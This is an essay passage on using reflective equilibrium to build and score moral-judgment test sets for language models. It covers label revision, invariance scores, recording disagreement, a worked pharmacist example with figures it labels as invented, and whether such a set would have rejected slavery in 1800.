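Rawls's 1951 procedure already allowed a good principle to overturn a verdict. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he made revising both principles and judgments central to his method and called the result reflective equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that a person begins with considered judgments, which Rawls called "provisional fixed points" because even these may change. She looks for principles that fit and explain them. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, she changes whichever she has less reason to keep, and continues until her judgments and principles all agree.

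In a narrow equilibrium, she makes only small changes to her first judgments. In a wide equilibrium, which Rawls preferred and the philosopher Norman Daniels developed in a 1979 paper, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories from fields such as psychology. Suppose she thinks that pushing the man is worse than dropping him, but is drawn to the principle that the method of killing makes no difference in itself. She may give up the verdict if she learns that bodily force explains people's verdicts and that some of those people reject that factor on reflection. If she concludes instead that the man's lost chance to struggle matters, she can keep the verdict and change the principle.

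Several writers want to use the method for AI. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) compares considered judgments to the human ratings used to train chatbots, and moral principles to the written "constitutions" that some companies train models to follow. The comparison is loose because raters' choices are often unrefined, and in some current systems the constitution can change the model's answers but is never revised in response to them. *Justice After Identity* (2026) suggests that language models could help by finding counterexamples and inconsistent judgments, but warns that they may write polished reconciliations where real disagreement remains.

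Revising verdicts changes what an agreement score means. Suppose a model matches 180 of 200 verdicts, and a rival matches 184. Engineers examine the first model's 20 mismatches, find its reasons persuasive in 12 of them, and change those labels. The first model's score rises from 90% to 96%. If the rival had matched 9 of the 12 old labels, it now matches only 178 verdicts, and its score falls from 92% to 89%. All 12 changes may be correct, but the engineers looked for mistakes only where the first model disagreed with the labels. They left in place any wrong labels that it matched, and they never considered the rival's reasons.

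To avoid a similar circularity in moral theory, Daniels required background theories to have some support besides the judgments that already support the principles. Otherwise the theories would only repeat those judgments in another form. Engineers could meet a comparable requirement by having people who haven't seen any model's answers review a random sample of all the verdicts, including those that every model matched. After the revision, they would need new cases for the test. The old set would still be a good record of what they had come to believe, but a model whose answers had influenced the revision would have an unfair advantage on it.

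New cases wouldn't help if the beliefs were coherent but wrong. The philosophers Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath objected in 2010 that someone could be calm, well informed and confident, meet all of Rawls's conditions for a considered judgment, and still start from the judgment that killing at random is morally required. If he kept this judgment and changed every belief that conflicted with it, he would reach an equilibrium that nobody else should accept. Kelly and McGrath would admit only judgments that a person is justified in holding at the start.

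Defenders answer that nobody can apply such a filter without relying on the moral and philosophical views that the method is supposed to examine. Rechnitzer and Schmidt argue in *Reflective Equilibrium is Enough* that the method works better if people assess suspect judgments as part of the process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the advocate of random killing to a creationist scientist, whose bad results don't discredit scientific procedure. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because other scientists can refute the creationist with evidence that doesn't depend on his assumptions. For an engineer, the objection means that agreement among principles and labels can show that a set of verdicts is consistent, but not that the starting judgments were right.

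### Designing the test around the remaining faults

Since no repair produces a set of verdicts free from error, engineers can also make the test depend less on the verdicts. One way is to present each case in several orders and wordings and record whether the model's verdict stays the same:

invariance score = cases with the same verdict in every version / all cases

This score doesn't require an accepted verdict, so mistakes in the labels can't affect it, but it does depend on the number of versions. A model that departs from its usual verdict 5% of the time, independently in each version, would be consistent on about 90% of cases with two versions but only 81% with four. For ratings, engineers could use the inconsistency score from *Fallible but improvable*, which adds up the gaps between the ratings of equivalent cases.

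A model that calls everything permissible would have a perfect invariance score, so each case also needs a companion in which a relevant fact differs and the verdict should change. Deciding which facts are relevant takes moral judgment, although few people would say that the order of two questions changes whether an act is wrong. In a second position paper, Jakob Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues argue that a model may sometimes be justified in being inconsistent if it has a recognisable reason and makes that reason clear. If invariance drops, engineers should therefore read the model's answers before rejecting it.

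For disputed cases, they can keep the whole spread of answers and score a model on how closely it predicts that spread. An average can hide disagreement. If half of the judges rate an act −5 and half rate it +5, the average is 0, the same as if everyone were neutral. *Justice After Identity* makes this point about moderate answers, which can hide clusters of people with incompatible values. Measuring a spread takes more judges than identifying a majority. When opinion is evenly divided, chance typically moves the percentage on each side by about 22 points with five judges and 5 points with a hundred.

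As with the cases about animals, engineers should keep some whole kinds of case out of training. The clearest verdicts are most useful as a check for gross failure. A model that gets 10% of clear cases wrong has about a 0.5% chance of getting 50 of them all right, while a model that gets 1% wrong has about a 61% chance. The check will therefore catch very bad models but let many slightly bad ones through, so engineers shouldn't use it to rank the models that pass.

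### One case from start to finish

Suppose the engineers begin with the rule "someone breaks a promise to one person to spare another a greater harm". They write a case in which a pharmacist has promised her last packet of a drug to a regular customer, who will recover without it, but slowly. Then a stranger arrives who will probably go blind without the drug, and she gives it to him.

They write two wordings, one stressing the broken promise and one stressing the stranger's sight. Half of the judges first read about a shopkeeper who promises a coat to one customer and sells it to another for more money. The other half first read about a man who misses a lunch date to save a drowning child. With 100 people in each group, the invented results are:

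| Share who call the pharmacist's act wrong | After the coat case | After the drowning case |
|---|---|---|
| "She breaks her promise" | 62% | 48% |
| "She saves his sight" | 46% | 32% |

An engineer would have entered "wrong" from the top left answers alone and "permissible" from the bottom right answers alone. The engineers now show everyone both wordings on one screen and let them change their answers. This time 40% call the act wrong, and the two orders differ by 4 points instead of 14. The engineers record the 40% instead of a single label. They also write a companion case in which the stranger has only a mild rash. 94% say that giving him the drug in this case is wrong, so the engineers add it to the clear verdicts.

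Three models that have seen no cases about broken promises in training then take the test:

| Model | Pharmacist case, four versions | Companion case |
|---|---|---|
| A | "Wrong" when the wording stresses the promise, otherwise "permissible" | "Wrong" |
| B | "Permissible" in all four | "Permissible" |
| C | "Permissible" in all four | "Wrong" |

Model A fails on invariance, although it would have matched the label from either of those two groups. Model B is stable but does not respond to the change in the facts. Model C passes both checks, but when the engineers ask it what share of people would call the pharmacist's act wrong, it predicts 10%, 30 points too low. The engineers have learned that model C handles this kind of case sensibly and underestimates how much people disagree about it, but not whether the pharmacist was right.

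The engineers could also apply Huemer's second rule by making the stranger a foreigner in some versions. If the judges were less willing to let him have the drug in those versions, the engineers would have a reason to discount those verdicts. But they would think of this check only if they already suspected that nationality was affecting the verdicts and believed that it shouldn't.

### Would such a set have rejected slavery in 1800?

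The same dependence on the builders' beliefs is much more serious when most of a society shares a mistake. Huemer notes that many cultures have accepted slavery, and thinks their members very likely had different intuitions about it from ours. In the United States in 1800, about 17% of the population was enslaved, but opinion was already divided. Pennsylvania had begun gradual abolition in 1780, and many Quakers condemned slavery. If engineers had built a set then with judges from the whole country, a rule that kept only cases with 95% agreement would probably have removed slavery from it. If the judges had all been South Carolina planters, the set might well have included "owning slaves is permissible" as a clear verdict.

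Invariance scoring could have exposed the problem if someone had written two versions of a case about selling a child, one with a white child and one with a black child. Most judges would presumably have condemned the first sale, and many would have accepted the second. But engineers who thought race was morally relevant would have seen the different verdicts as correct. They might even have used the pair as a companion test and marked down any model that gave both cases the same verdict.

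Huemer's rules would have done better. Two of them count against the slave owners' verdicts, because slave owners profited from slavery and were approving of their own society's practices. But his rule against intuitions that few people share could have counted against the abolitionists. And discrediting the verdict "permissible" does not establish "wrong", so at most the rules could have left slavery unlabeled.

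Reflective equilibrium offered a way to go further. People who accepted slavery also thought it wrong to kidnap strangers, beat the innocent and take children from their mothers. Abolitionists argued from judgments like these, and anyone who applied them to everyone would have had to condemn slavery. But defenders of slavery could restore consistency by adding an exception for black people, much as Kant's theory, according to Powers, allowed unequal marriage. A preference for simple principles would have counted against that exception, but only for people who didn't already find it obvious.

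Filtering for confident verdicts might have done harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone with far-right views who sees some appeal in liberty and equality but has little confidence in these judgments. Excluding them would remove the ones most likely to improve his views. A set of clear verdicts would likewise have kept a planter's firm belief that he was entitled to sell a child and left out his occasional unease about doing so, even though the unease would have been better evidence.

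Recording the full spread of answers would have preserved the abolitionists' dissent. A fair sample of adults would also have included enslaved people, who had the most to say about slavery, but engineers in 1800 would probably not have asked them. Following all these steps would therefore most likely have produced a set that marked slavery as disputed. That would have been far better than rewarding a model for approving of slavery, but it would not have given the engineers grounds to reject a model that did.

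Powers suggests that later generations may be horrified by how we treat animals today. People who enjoy eating meat benefit from believing that it is permissible, and Huemer lists this as one way self-interest can bias moral judgment. Engineers today could discount such verdicts or record them as disputed, but they could not correct the sample as engineers in 1800 could have, because animals can't answer the questions.
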